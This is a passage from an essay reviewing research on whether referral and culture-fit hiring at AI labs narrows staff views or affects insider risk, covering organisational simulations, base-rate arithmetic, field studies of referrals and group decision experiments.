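Some evidence supports the predicted uniformity. In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues compared about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations and found that managers within an organisation had relatively similar personalities. The study does not show whether they became more alike over time, and it measured personality rather than views about AI. Billsberry also reviews a study of 93 top management teams at banks and financial firms, in which executives who differed most from their colleagues were more likely to leave. However, that study measured age, education and experience, and another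 study, of four British organisations, found no sign of this kind of attrition.

The evidence for attraction is weaker. Billsberry compared the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with those of the companies' staff and senior managers, and of people seeking similar work elsewhere. Applicants resembled others in their line of work, but once he allowed for this, their values were no closer to those of the company they had chosen than to those of the other eight. If AI is similar, views may narrow when people decide to work on frontier models, before they choose between labs. But labs advertise their missions much more than utilities do, so attraction to a particular employer may be stronger.

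Jackson and Chung also describe forces that push organisations towards difference, so Schneider's cycle need not end in complete uniformity. A lab may need lawyers, policy staff and security engineers from outside its founders' circle, and a lab that grows rapidly can run out of like-minded candidates.

### What narrowing costs

None of these models shows that a narrower range of views leads to worse decisions. Organisation theorists and philosophers have studied whether it does by simulating groups trying to find a correct answer.

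James March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organisation whose members start with random beliefs about many questions, each of which has a right answer. Members gradually adopt the organisation's official beliefs, while the official beliefs shift towards those of members who have more right answers than the organisation does. When members conform quickly, the organisation ends up with fewer right answers, because people abandon correct beliefs before the organisation has learned from them.

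March also let members leave and replaced them with recruits whose beliefs were random. Where members conformed quickly, a moderate amount of turnover improved the organisation's knowledge. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they knew different things. Referral hiring would weaken this benefit if recruits arrived sharing their referrers' mistakes. A culture interview that favoured people who quickly adopt the organisation's prevailing views would also weaken it. The result assumes that the organisation can recognise which members know more than it does, but a lab may not find out who was right about the dangers of future AI models until much later.

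Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) models scientists choosing between two methods, one of which works better. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better and shares the results with colleagues. If all the scientists see each other's results, a few unlucky trials can lead the whole community to drop the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman's historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which researchers largely abandoned after a 1954 study failed to find the bacteria and took up again only in the 1980s.

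In Zollman's simulations, communities settled on the better of two methods more often when scientists saw fewer of each other's results, or when they began with strong opinions that took a lot of evidence to shift. With both features together, disagreement lasted so long that the community failed to settle on the better method. Disagreement therefore helps when it lasts long enough for scientists to test both methods and then gives way to evidence. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, such as when the two methods differ little or each scientist has little data. Forecasting the behaviour of future models is arguably that kind of problem, unlike testing a known bug.

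In *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page found that teams of randomly chosen problem solvers did slightly better than teams of the best individual solvers. In their model, solvers searched for high values on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value. Each solver followed a rule such as "look 3, then 7, then 12 steps ahead, and move if the value is higher". Team members worked in relay, each starting where the previous one got stuck. The best solvers tended to use similar rules, so they got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough random team beats a team of the best individuals.

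The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) criticized this work in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* She found an error in the theorem, which an extra assumption fixes, but argued that the repaired version is trivial. It assumes that whenever a team is stuck short of the best answer, some available solver can improve on the team's answer. A large random team will include such solvers, while the "best" team is in effect copies of one solver. Thompson also argued that the simulation showed only that randomness helps in a search, which computer scientists already knew.

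The criticism of the theorem is convincing, so the theorem gives a lab no reason to think that hiring at random would beat hiring for skill. The simulation withstands criticism better. Daniel Singer argues in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that the winning teams do well because their members' rules differ. But Grim, Singer and colleagues found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) that teams of the best solvers can win when values are less random, so that what works in one place tends to work nearby. Expertise matters more in such problems, which probably include much of engineering.

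Every solver in Hong and Page's model also searches for the same thing, the highest value on the ring. Their diversity is what Harrison and Klein call variety, a difference in kind of knowledge or method. The model could apply to a team looking for flaws in a safety test, but it does not apply to a dispute over how much danger is acceptable, because colleagues would disagree about which points on the ring were high.

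### False alarms when insiders are rare

Hiring for trust is partly an attempt to detect harmful people, which is very difficult because they are rare. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (US National Research Council, 2003), a review of lie-detector tests, illustrates the arithmetic with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, who take a fairly accurate test.

| Result, with the test set to catch most spies | Spies | Innocent staff |
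|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 1,598 |
| Pass | 2 | 8,392 |

Only one in 200 people who fail the polygraph is a spy. If the test requires stronger evidence to fail someone, only about 40 innocent people fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The result depends on the base rate of one in 1,000 and the test's false-alarm rate, which is 16 per cent at the setting in the table. The same reasoning applies to any other check, such as a culture interview or a colleague's unease about a friend. At a lab of 2,500 people with the same base rate, a check this accurate would catch two insiders and wrongly flag about 400 staff.

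A lab could give a second check to everyone who fails the first. If the second check is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to the first one's, about 6 spies and 256 innocent people would fail both, or about 40 innocent people for each spy. But two checks that rely on what a candidate's friends say would probably make the same mistakes, so the second would add little.

If referrals do bring in more honest people, a flagged employee is even less likely to be a spy. Suppose vouching halves the base rate, so that 5 of the 10,000 employees are spies. The same test then catches 4 of them but still flags about 1,600 innocent people, or 400 for each spy caught. A lab that flagged staff for holding unusual opinions would have the same problem, and most of the innocent people it flagged would be dissenters.

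### When one harmful person knows another

The polygraph table counts harmful people individually, so it doesn't measure correlated risk, which is the chance that they arrive in groups. A good referral system can make each hire less likely to be harmful while making it more likely that any harmful hires arrive in groups.

In a hypothetical case, one in 1,000 employees whom nobody vouched for is harmful, and vouching halves that risk to one in 2,000. But harmful people tend to know each other, so if one member of a closely linked pair is harmful, there is a 5 per cent chance that the other is too.

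| Chance that... | Two unlinked, unvouched staff | A linked, vouched pair |
|---|---|---|
| at least one is harmful | 0.001999 | 0.000975 |
| both are harmful | 0.000001 | 0.000025 |

The linked pair is about half as likely as the unlinked pair to include a harmful person, but 25 times as likely to consist of two (0.0005 × 0.05 against 0.001 × 0.001). This result depends heavily on the assumed 5 per cent chance that one member of the linked pair is harmful if the other is. However, the linked pair is the greater joint danger whenever that chance is above 0.2 per cent, so the conclusion would hold even if 5 per cent were a large overestimate. The table may understate the difference, because two harmful strangers would still have to find and trust each other before they could work together. Real groups of colluding insiders exist, but their number alone is not enough to estimate the 5 per cent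 figure.

Whether vouching makes the lab safer overall depends on how much more damage two harmful people do than one. If a pair does twice as much, vouching clearly helps. With these numbers, vouching increases expected damage only if a pair does more than about 44 times as much. That seems unlikely for most thefts and leaks, since one person with access can copy a file alone.

Some safeguards, however, are designed so that only a pair can defeat them. If a lab requires two employees to approve any copying of a model's weights, for example, the risk depends on the chance that both are harmful. That chance is 25 times as high for two friends as for two unvouched strangers. If the lab instead picks two vouched employees with no link to each other, the chance falls to 0.00000025, a hundredth of the chance for two friends. To do this, the lab would need to record who referred whom and who had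 worked together before, which is much easier than judging anyone's character.

The same links can help an investigation. Suppose a lab discovers a harmful insider and checks 20 of that person's close contacts with a test as accurate as the one in the polygraph table. Under the 5 per cent assumption, one of the 20 is harmful. The test would probably identify that person and would wrongly flag about 3 others. That is far fewer than hundreds of false alarms for each insider, but the 3 would still need a fair way to clear their names.

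## Workplace records and field experiments on referrals

The models in the previous section depend on quantities that can only be measured in real workplaces, such as how closely recruits resemble the people who referred them. Economists and sociologists have tried to estimate these quantities from employers' records and, more recently, field experiments. Most of the evidence comes from call centres, shops, trucking and finance. A few studies cover technology firms, but none covers an AI lab.

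Fernandez, Castilla and Moore (1998), in *Social Capital at Work*, used hiring data from a phone centre to distinguish three ways an employer might gain from referrals. In the "richer pool" account, employees' friends are better applicants than the people who answer an advert. In the "better match" account, the referrer helps both sides judge whether the job suits the candidate by passing on information that a CV or an advert leaves out. In the "social enrichment" account, a recruit works better or stays longer because a friend is there. Only the first two could help a lab avoid hiring a thief, because social enrichment affects how people behave after they are hired.

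### From application to job offer

Brown, Setren and Topa (2014), in *Do Informal Referrals Lead to Better Matches?*, followed 62,127 applications to a US financial company with between 2,000 and 5,000 employees. People with referrals made up 6 per cent of applicants, 21 per cent of interviewees and 29 per cent of the 340 hires. About one in 40 referred applicants got a job, compared with one in 240 of the others.

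Part of this gap could arise because employees recommend people for jobs with fewer applicants. After Brown and colleagues adjusted for this and for each job's level and requirements, a referred applicant was still more than twice as likely to get an interview as someone from an internet job board and, once interviewed, about 40 per cent more likely to get an offer. The company's files contained little about the applicants, so the researchers could not tell how much of the difference came from referred applicants being better candidates and how much from the company giving extra weight to recommendations. In either case, a lab that receives very few of its applications through referrals could still hire a large share of its staff that way.

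Official counts of referrals can also be too low. At the European grocery chain that Friebel and colleagues studied, formal referrals never exceeded 5 per cent of new staff during the experiment, even in the shops with the largest bonus. But 27 per cent of newly hired cashiers surveyed had heard about the job from a friend or relative at the firm. These informal tips bring in employees' acquaintances, so they could make a workforce more alike, but they don't give the employer the information that a proper recommendation provides.

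Formal programmes are probably more important in technology. Friebel and colleagues cite a website that mainly covers American technology firms. The companies listed there made an average of 33 per cent of their hires through referral programmes in 2019. Companies proud of their programmes may be more likely to be listed, so the industry average could be lower.

Petersen, Saporta and Seidel (2000), in *Offering a Job*, examined all 35,229 people who applied to a mid-sized high-technology firm over ten years. Applicants from ethnic minorities were less likely to succeed, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how each person came to apply. Minority applicants benefited less from the personal contacts that most often led to a job. Men and women did about equally well at every stage.

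A lack of contacts could hold back people with unusual opinions in the same way. A researcher who thinks AI risk is exaggerated might face no hostility in an interview at a safety-minded lab but still have nobody there to recommend them. Whether this happens depends on how much researchers tend to befriend people who share their views, which the study did not measure.

Interviews can give referred applicants a further advantage. In *You'd Be Perfect for This*, Burks, Cowgill and colleagues (2013) analysed records from nine large firms, including call centres, a trucking company and a technology company. At the technology company, referred applicants scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher in interviews than other applicants, or 0.16 after the researchers allowed for other differences. Favouritism by friends is unlikely to explain this, because the company assigned interviewers almost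 at random and only 3 per cent of them later turned out to be friends of the applicant.

However, interviewers can favour a familiar type of person without knowing the individual. The company's interviews were unstructured, and it encouraged interviewers to judge candidates from their own perspectives. One of its recruiters told Burks and colleagues that a referrer can vouch for whether someone will "fit in with the group". In the call centres, where applicants took tests of job skills, the referred group's advantage was only 0.05 standard deviations. The two jobs are very different, but the higher interview scores may partly reflect similarity to the interviewers.

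In *Are Referrals More Productive or More Likeable*, Shwed and Kalev (2013) argue that personal ties can bias how a firm evaluates its workers. They examined this using data on sales employees' productivity and evaluations. A similar bias would matter for insider risk, since colleagues might rate a friend's friend as trustworthy before seeing any evidence.

### How closely recruits resemble their referrers

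At the financial company, Brown and colleagues could match most referral hires to their referrers. Of these pairs, 63.5 per cent were of the same sex and 71.5 per cent were of the same ethnicity, and most were similar in age.

The company would not release the make-up of its workforce, so we cannot tell whether these figures for sex and ethnicity reflect homophily or only the matches that chance would produce. If half of the staff and half of the recruits were women, random pairing would match sex 50 per cent of the time, and the observed 63.5 per cent would be a clear excess. If three-quarters of both groups were men, random pairing would give 62.5 per cent, and the observed figure would barely exceed chance.

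The referrer held a higher grade than the recruit in 48 per cent of pairs and a lower grade in only 4 per cent. The second figure may be low because junior employees' friends are not qualified for senior jobs. If a lab's referrals follow the same pattern, the people it hires this way will reflect the views of its senior staff more than those of its newest researchers.

Burks and colleagues had better data, from the trucking company, on how similar referrers were to the people they referred. They compared referrers who lived in the same area, which removes much of the similarity due to local demographics. An African-American driver was 45 percentage points more likely than other drivers to refer an African-American. A driver who was ten years older than another referred people who were about three years older on average. Drivers also tended to refer people who shared their sex, marital status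 and smoking habits. Friebel and colleagues also found demographic similarity between referrers and the people they referred at the grocery chain.

The truckers' 45-point gap in referrals by ethnicity is slightly smaller than the gap assumed for the invented lab in the previous section, where people with the minority view were 50 points more likely than their colleagues to refer somebody who held it. That assumption may well be too strong, since friends often overestimate how much they agree. On the other hand, people who work on AI safety often meet because of their views.

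Referred drivers also resembled their referrers in how they drove. If a driver averaged 100 miles a week more than the typical driver, the people they referred averaged 29 miles more. People referred by a driver who had had an accident were 14 per cent more likely to have one themselves. The researchers controlled for where the drivers lived and worked, so dangerous local roads are unlikely to explain the link.

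This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring correlated risk, and the correlation is weak. In the previous section's example, two vouched friends were more likely than two unvouched strangers to both be harmful only if one friend being harmful made the other at least four times as likely to be. An increase of 14 per cent is far below that threshold. But accidents depend partly on luck and on other drivers, which would hide much of any similarity in character. Malice could also spread in ways that carelessness does not, because a thief has a reason to seek out other thieves.

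### Quits, patents and ideas

The most consistent finding about referral hires is that they stay longer. The table compares their risk of leaving with that of other staff. The figure for the bank comes from a 2005 study by Emilio Castilla, as Burks and colleagues report it.

| Workplace | Referral hires' risk of leaving, compared with other staff |
|---|---|
| Call centre of one bank (Castilla) | 44% lower |
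| US financial company (Brown and colleagues) | 16% lower |
| Nine firms in three industries (Burks and colleagues) | 10–30% lower |
| European grocery chain (Friebel and colleagues) | 45% lower |

Of these workplaces, only the technology company among the nine resembles a research lab. However, Brown and colleagues also mention Simon and Warner's analysis of a 1972 survey of American scientists and engineers, in which people who had found their jobs through a referral recalled staying in them longer.

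A lower quit rate reduces two sources of insider risk, because each departure sends somebody who knows the lab's secrets to a new employer and requires a replacement whom nobody inside has yet observed. But in James March's simulation, a moderate flow of newcomers improved an organisation's knowledge when its members conformed quickly. A lab full of referral hires might update its beliefs more slowly simply because fewer people leave.

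The evidence on performance is more mixed. Castilla found that referral hires at the bank answered 3.5 per cent more calls an hour than their colleagues, but the sample was a few hundred workers. Burks and colleagues studied many more call-centre staff, found no such advantage, and could rule out one a tenth as large. Referred and unreferred workers also scored similarly on tests of cognitive ability and personality.

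Referred workers did differ from other hires in rare but important outcomes. Referred truckers were 12 per cent less likely to have a preventable accident. At the technology company, referral hires were about 20 per cent more likely to develop a patent, although only 6 per cent of all staff ever did. The gap was about the same size when patents were weighted by citations, so it was not due to trivial patents.

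The company also ran an online board where any employee could propose a new business or technology idea. Referral hires posted 8 to 9 per cent more ideas than comparable colleagues, and fellow employees rated these ideas no lower. This is some evidence against the worry that referrals narrow the range of views in a firm, since one might expect fewer new ideas from referral hires if they thought alike. Of the workplaces in these studies, this one is the most relevant to AI labs.

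The idea board is a poor measure of viewpoint diversity. Ten engineers who agree about the company's purpose can propose ten different products. Management had also asked for these ideas, whereas an employee who wants to delay a release is opposing what management wants. Referral hires might be more comfortable posting because they already have a friend at the company. If so, that comfort could also help them voice dissent, but no one seems to have tested this.

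The effects of referrals also seem to vary by job grade. At the financial company, referred support staff started on salaries 8.6 per cent higher than comparable unreferred colleagues, and referred staff in the middle grades started on 3.4 per cent more. Referred executives started on 4.5 per cent less than other executives, and they were more than twice as likely to leave as unreferred staff in the middle grades. The company had few referred executives, so the difference in leaving rates could be due to chance.

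If starting pay reflects how much an employer learns from a recommendation, the company learned most from recommendations of people with the shortest track records. A frontier researcher has publications, code and a reputation that a lab can check without asking a friend, so a friend can mainly add a judgement of character. Salaries are a poor guide to how good that judgement is.

Across all grades, the company initially paid referral hires 2.1 per cent more than comparable colleagues, but the difference had gone by the third year, and from the fifth year the unreferred staff earned more. Promotion rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. One explanation for the change in pay is that managers were surer of referral hires at first and later came to know everyone equally well. A lab that relies on vouching might likewise need it less as it observes people's work, provided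 that it also observes those whom a friend has vouched for.

### Better information or a friend at work

Employers might see these advantages because referrals help them choose better workers or because friends help each other at work. In an online labour market, Pallais and Sands (2016) ran field experiments that could separate these two explanations. Brown and colleagues report that referred workers performed better and left less often, even in jobs for which nobody had referred them and where their referrer was not present. The recommendation must therefore have carried information about the worker. Referred workers were even more productive when they worked with their own referrer, so working together also had some effect.

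Burks and colleagues attribute their results almost entirely to selection. One of their tests checked whether more recruits quit soon after their referrer had earned a bonus, as might happen if recruits delayed quitting out of loyalty. At the trucking company, a driver who referred an experienced recruit received half the bonus only if the recruit stayed for six months. The researchers found no such rise in quitting there or in call centres with thresholds of 30 or 90 days.

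This weakens a common argument for trusting referral hires, that they will behave well to avoid embarrassing the friend who recommended them. If recruits would not delay leaving by a few days to earn that friend a few hundred dollars, concern for the referrer may not restrain them much. However, a theft would hurt the referrer far more than a lost bonus, and some recruits may not have known the exact date the bonus was due.

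Rachel Heath found a stronger tie between referrers and recruits in a study of Bangladeshi garment workers, which Burks and colleagues also describe. When a recruit's wages fell, the referrer's wages fell too. In Heath's account, the factory holds the referrer responsible for the recruit's effort, which gives the referrer a reason to monitor the recruit. A lab could copy this by holding staff responsible for the people they vouch for. But a referrer who noticed a friend copying files would then face a penalty for reporting it, and might prefer to handle it privately.

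### When one of a pair leaves

Evidence from real workplaces gives some support to the exit chains in the previous section's models. Castilla told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that a referrer's departure from the call centre made the recruit significantly more likely to leave soon afterwards, even when the recruit had been there for some time. Recruits who stayed did worse at their jobs once the referrer had gone. Castilla thought losing a friend might have made them unhappy with the workplace.

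Making a referral may also affect whether the referrer stays. Researchers writing for the Wisconsin School of Business report that employees became less likely to quit once someone they had referred joined the firm. If the recruit then left, the referrer became more likely to leave too.

Burks and colleagues looked for the same pattern among truckers but found no clear evidence of it. About 2.4 per cent of drivers quit in any week, and the rate was 0.3 percentage points higher when a driver's referrer left, a difference small enough to be chance. Their data are also consistent with a rise of up to 0.7 points, nearly a third of the normal rate. Truckers spend their days alone in a cab, while call-centre staff sit together, and an AI lab is much more like a call centre in this respect.

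If employees leave when the person who referred them does, a lab could lose viewpoint diversity faster than the number of unhappy staff would suggest. Suppose a researcher who thinks the lab is moving too fast has brought in four friends with similar opinions. If the researcher resigns, some of the four may follow, including people who would otherwise have stayed and argued. Insider risk could also rise for a while, because several people who know one another, and who may share a grievance, would be preparing to leave at the same time while they still had access.

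### What referrers gain

When people refer someone for a job, their employer wants the best candidate, but their friends and relatives want the job. Beaman and Magruder (2012) studied this conflict in Kolkata, India, by paying people to do a laboratory task and then inviting them to refer someone for the next round. Some referrers received a fixed fee, and others received more if their recruit performed well.

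Referrers whose pay depended on their recruits' performance chose relatives less often and co-workers more often. Those who had done well on the task also brought in better performers. They evidently knew which of their acquaintances were capable but needed an incentive to refer them. Referrers who had done badly did not pick better recruits even with that incentive, which supports the advice to rely on referrals from strong employees.

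The trucking company's profits show the same pattern. Referred drivers earned the company an average of $2,201 each over their whole time there, after the cost of any bonus, compared with $1,756 for other drivers. But all of the advantage came from recruits referred by highly productive drivers. Recruits referred by the less productive half of drivers earned the company less than drivers with no referral.

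An employer can identify a productive trucker from weekly mileage. Identifying which employees are good judges of a friend's honesty is much harder, because most employees, careful or not, will never have recommended someone who turned out to be a thief. A lab could track how each referrer's recruits turned out, but betrayals are so rare that the record would take decades to become useful.

Friebel and colleagues tested how the size of the reward affects referrals by assigning some shops a programme with no bonus and others a bonus of 50, 90 or 120 euros per recruit. The largest bonus was about 40 per cent of a cashier's monthly pay. The shops with no bonus produced no referrals. Larger bonuses produced more referrals, but the recruits were more likely to leave. With the 50-euro bonus, referral hires were 85 per cent less likely to leave in a given month than comparable colleagues, but with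 the 120-euro bonus they were only 35 per cent less likely. A plausible reason is that people recommend only the friends they are surest about when the reward is small, and become less choosy as it grows.

Even in the shops with bonuses, employees made only 88 referrals in thirteen months. Surveys suggested they saw the work as unattractive and hesitated to recommend it to people they cared about. By contrast, a job at an AI lab can be worth a great deal to a friend, so employees may make referrals without any bonus and may be tempted to do so as a favour. A lab that wants honest recommendations may therefore gain little by paying for them and more by asking referrers how they know the candidate and what reservations they have.

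Referrers also respond to what an employer asks for. In Malawi, Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2018) recruited survey staff for a research organisation. They asked some applicants to refer a man, others a woman, and others anyone they liked. Men with a free choice referred few women, even when they were paid according to their candidate's performance, although men asked to refer a woman could find qualified ones.

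The men in Malawi knew suitable women but did not think of them first, or did not choose them. Researchers at a lab may similarly know capable people who disagree with the lab's approach and never suggest them. Asking them "Who is the best critic of our safety work that you know?" would take almost no effort. Its success would depend on whether the critics wanted to join and whether they passed the culture interview.

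### Hiring for fit

Referrals are only one part of trust-based hiring, and there is separate research on employers that select for culture. *Organizational Blueprints for Success in High-Tech Start-Ups* (Baron and Hannan, 2002) describes a study that followed nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley. The researchers asked founders about their original ideas for what would bind employees to the company, how it would choose them, and how it would coordinate their work.

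A common model among founders, which Baron and Hannan call the "commitment" model, combined strong emotional attachment to the company, selection for cultural fit and control through colleagues rather than formal rules. Other founders chose people for specific skills or for long-term potential. Companies that began with the commitment model were the least likely to fail. Companies that later changed their model, whichever it was, lost more staff and failed more often.

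Anthropic's leaders describe their company in terms close to the commitment model, emphasizing trust and a shared mission. The result suggests that hiring for fit can serve a young technology company well, but it does not isolate the effect of fit, because founders who hired for it also differed in the other two respects and perhaps in many more. Survival is also a limited measure of success for a lab, because a company can prosper for years while everyone in it shares a mistaken belief about the dangers of its product.

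The finding about change suggests a difficulty for any lab that wants to drop its culture interview. Staff who joined because they expected committed colleagues might see the decision as a broken promise. If they left, the lab could lose the people who care most about safety while trying to widen its range of views on the subject.

Interviewers who select for fit can also end up selecting for something other than what the company meant by it. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at elite law firms, investment banks and consultancies, and observed one firm's recruitment from the inside. The employers' interviewers wanted competent candidates, but they also looked for people who resembled them in leisure pursuits, experiences and manner. They often gave shared culture more weight than productivity.

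None of those similarities had an obvious connection with the work. An interviewer who had rowed at university might feel an immediate bond with a candidate who rowed, and call it good fit. At an AI lab, the two might instead have read the same blogs, belonged to the same student society or picked up the same vocabulary for talking about risk. These similarities are not a reliable sign of how much a candidate cares about safety.

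Structured questions may limit this kind of drift. Asking every candidate how they would feel if the company gave up its ambitions for the sake of safety at least tests something related to the mission, and interviewers can compare the answers. The firms Rivera studied left evaluators largely free to decide what fit meant. Anthropic apparently gives its interviewers suggested questions but not a full script, which would put it somewhere in between.

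### Weighing reliability against likeness

The studies are good evidence that referrals carry information about reliability. Referred hires stay longer in almost every workplace studied, and in the online experiments they performed better even when they weren't working with the friend who referred them. The lower accident rate among referred truckers is also encouraging for a lab worried about carelessness.

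The evidence that referred hires resemble existing staff is strong for demographic traits and weaker for other traits. Similarity in sex, age and ethnicity appears wherever researchers have been able to measure it properly, and at one technology firm differences in contacts explained the entire disadvantage of minority applicants. Similarity in behaviour was modest, however, and the only evidence on originality favours referred hires.

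Some caution is needed in applying both sets of findings to an AI lab. Referred truckers and cashiers mainly learn from a friend what the job is like, so fewer of them are disappointed and quit. Applicants to a frontier lab already know a good deal about the lab from the news. Work at a lab also depends on beliefs about the future in a way that driving a truck does not, so friends who recommend each other may be selecting on opinion to a degree that would never show up in studies of truckers or cashiers.

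None of these data include workers' opinions, but a lab could collect them fairly cheaply with an anonymous survey that asked staff about AI risk and how they were hired. If it surveyed recruits in their first week and again a year later, it could also tell whether referral hires already agreed with their colleagues when they joined or came to agree with them later.

Betrayal is harder to study because it is rare and people hide it. Outside research on fraud among well-connected executives, the closest measure in this literature is probably the share of each shop's stock that went missing, which the grocery chain recorded in its accounts. That share includes spoiled food and other losses as well as theft, so it cannot be used to identify a dishonest cashier or the person who recommended them.

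## Laboratory experiments on similar groups and dissent

Psychologists have assembled groups, given them a problem and watched how they decided, to test whether groups of friends, or of people who agree, make worse decisions than mixed groups. Most participants have been students who met for an hour or two.

### Janis's theory of groupthink

Irving Janis developed his theory of groupthink in the early 1970s to explain disastrous decisions by American leaders, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He compared them with two decisions he thought leaders had made well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that members of a close-knit group under pressure come to care more about agreeing than about examining the decision.

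*Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) lists the conditions that Janis thought most likely to cause groupthink. The group is cohesive and cut off from experts, has no methodical way of weighing options, and has a leader who pushes a favoured solution. Its members are under stress, have low self-esteem, and have little hope of finding a better solution. Janis added a shared ideology to the list after studying the Watergate cover-up. He expected members of such groups to think the group invulnerable and morally right, and to keep their doubts to themselves. He also expected some to act as "mindguards", who shield the others from unwelcome information.

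Several of these conditions could apply to a frontier lab, where staff share a mission, keep secrets and feel they are racing rivals. But this is a reason to worry only if the conditions have the effects Janis expected.

Laboratory tests have given little support to Janis's view that cohesion is the most important cause of groupthink. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed eleven laboratory studies in which researchers made groups cohesive by, for example, telling members that their personalities matched or putting friends together. In three of the studies, members of cohesive groups held back their opinions less than members of less cohesive groups did. However, in one of the three, cohesive groups discouraged dissent more, and in another they were more confident in their decisions.

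Esser also describes a meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues, which statistically combined the results of nine experiments and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. The researchers found tentative evidence that cohesion harms decisions in large groups when it comes from members liking one another, rather than from commitment to the task or pride in the group. If so, friendships formed through referrals would be more of a concern at a lab than devotion to its mission.

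The evidence on leadership is more consistent. Groups with directive leaders generally mentioned fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions. In an experiment by Leana, groups tended to accept a solution their leader had announced early, although their members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups agreed with their own groups' solutions. A chief executive could therefore hire people with very different views and still hear only one of those views in meetings.

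Turner and Pratkanis are more critical of groupthink theory. They point out that few experiments produced the bad decisions that groupthink is supposed to cause, and that directive leaders limited discussion without measurably worsening the outcome. No study had confirmed the full sequence from causes to symptoms to poor decisions. However, researchers had done fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years, which left much of the theory untested rather than refuted.

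Cohesion may do harm mainly in combination with a threat. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues gave some groups a shared label to build cohesion, and warned some that trainers would show a video of their discussion to classes if they performed badly. Groups with both the label and the warning made poor decisions, but so did groups with neither, which makes the finding hard to interpret. In a further experiment, threatened groups did better if they had an excuse for failing. A lab facing public criticism might resemble the threatened groups.

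Historical cases give some support to Janis's later addition, shared ideology. Esser reports that McCauley re-examined eight decisions by American leaders, six of which he classed as groupthink. All eight groups were cohesive, so cohesion could not explain why six showed groupthink and two did not. The best predictors were isolation, a leader who promoted a solution, and similarity among members. But eight cases, most of them chosen by Janis to develop his theory, are too few to establish that hiring similar people causes bad decisions.

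### Facts that stay with one person

A group can also decide badly without any pressure to agree, if its members don't share what they know. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which each member has different facts and the group can identify the best option only by pooling them.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give an example in which seven facts favour one option and four favour another. Suppose three colleagues at a lab must decide whether to delay a model's release, and each reason for or against is equally good.

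| Colleague | Known reasons to delay | Known reasons to release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tester | 1, 2, 3 | All four |
| Engineer | 1, 4, 5 | All four |
| Policy adviser | 1, 6, 7 | All four |
| All three together | All seven | All four |

Suppose three colleagues are deciding whether to release a model. Each knows three reasons to delay and four to release, so all three start out favouring release. If they shared everything they knew, they would find seven reasons to delay and change their minds.

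They are unlikely to share everything, though, and a reason that all three know is more likely to come up because any of them can mention it. If each colleague has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any reason they know, a reason known to all three has a 66 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30 per cent for a reason known to only one. On average, 2.6 reasons to release and 2.5 to delay will come up in the meeting. Delay has lost its advantage even though nobody argued for a side. In real discussions, people also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, which would push this group further towards release.

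Stasser and Titus tested the idea with groups of four students choosing among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information among the members, only 18 per cent did. Discussion mostly reminded members of the good points of the candidate they already preferred.

Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed information known to a single member, so longer meetings will not help if people keep repeating what everybody knows.

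Referral hiring could make this problem worse, because people from the same circle may all start with the same preference, as the three colleagues did. It could also reduce the problem, because they may know more of the same facts, leaving fewer that only one person knows. But that would not help if nobody in the circle knew the facts needed to correct the group's mistake.

### Disagreement before the discussion

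Stasser and Titus expected groups to share more information if their members disagreed at the start. They gave some groups information that divided support between two inferior candidates, and gave others information that favoured a single inferior candidate. Only 12 per cent of the divided groups chose the best candidate, compared with 24 per cent of the others, a difference that could have been due to chance. All seven divided groups that succeeded happened to include at least two members who already favoured the best candidate.

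In a better test, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006, *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*) asked students which of four pilots an airline should hire, then used the answers to form groups of three with the disagreements they wanted to study. They told every group that its members had different information and that one candidate was clearly the best.

| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
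|---|---|
| All favoured the same inferior candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, but nobody favoured the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one member favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Another 19 groups, whose members all had full information, chose correctly every time. Among the groups whose members disagreed, it made no difference whether one person differed from the other two or all three favoured different candidates.

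Disagreement seems to have helped mainly by making people talk more. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71 per cent of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent in groups that agreed. Members of one unanimous group told each other which candidate they preferred and chose that candidate without mentioning a single fact.

The evidence that disagreement helps when everyone is wrong is fairly weak, since the rise from 7 to 26 per cent only just reached statistical significance. There is much clearer evidence that groups did better when somebody already favoured the right answer. If a lab's hiring excludes people with a view that turns out to be correct, nobody in its meetings will favour that view, and recruiters can't know in advance which view it will be.

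The benefit was much smaller among professionals. Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave a similar task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. Only 8 of the 42 groups that reached a decision chose the best of three candidates for a management job. In 16 groups, one member favoured that candidate at the start, and 2 of those groups chose correctly. In 7 of the 16, each member had initially favoured a different candidate, and none of those 7 chose correctly.

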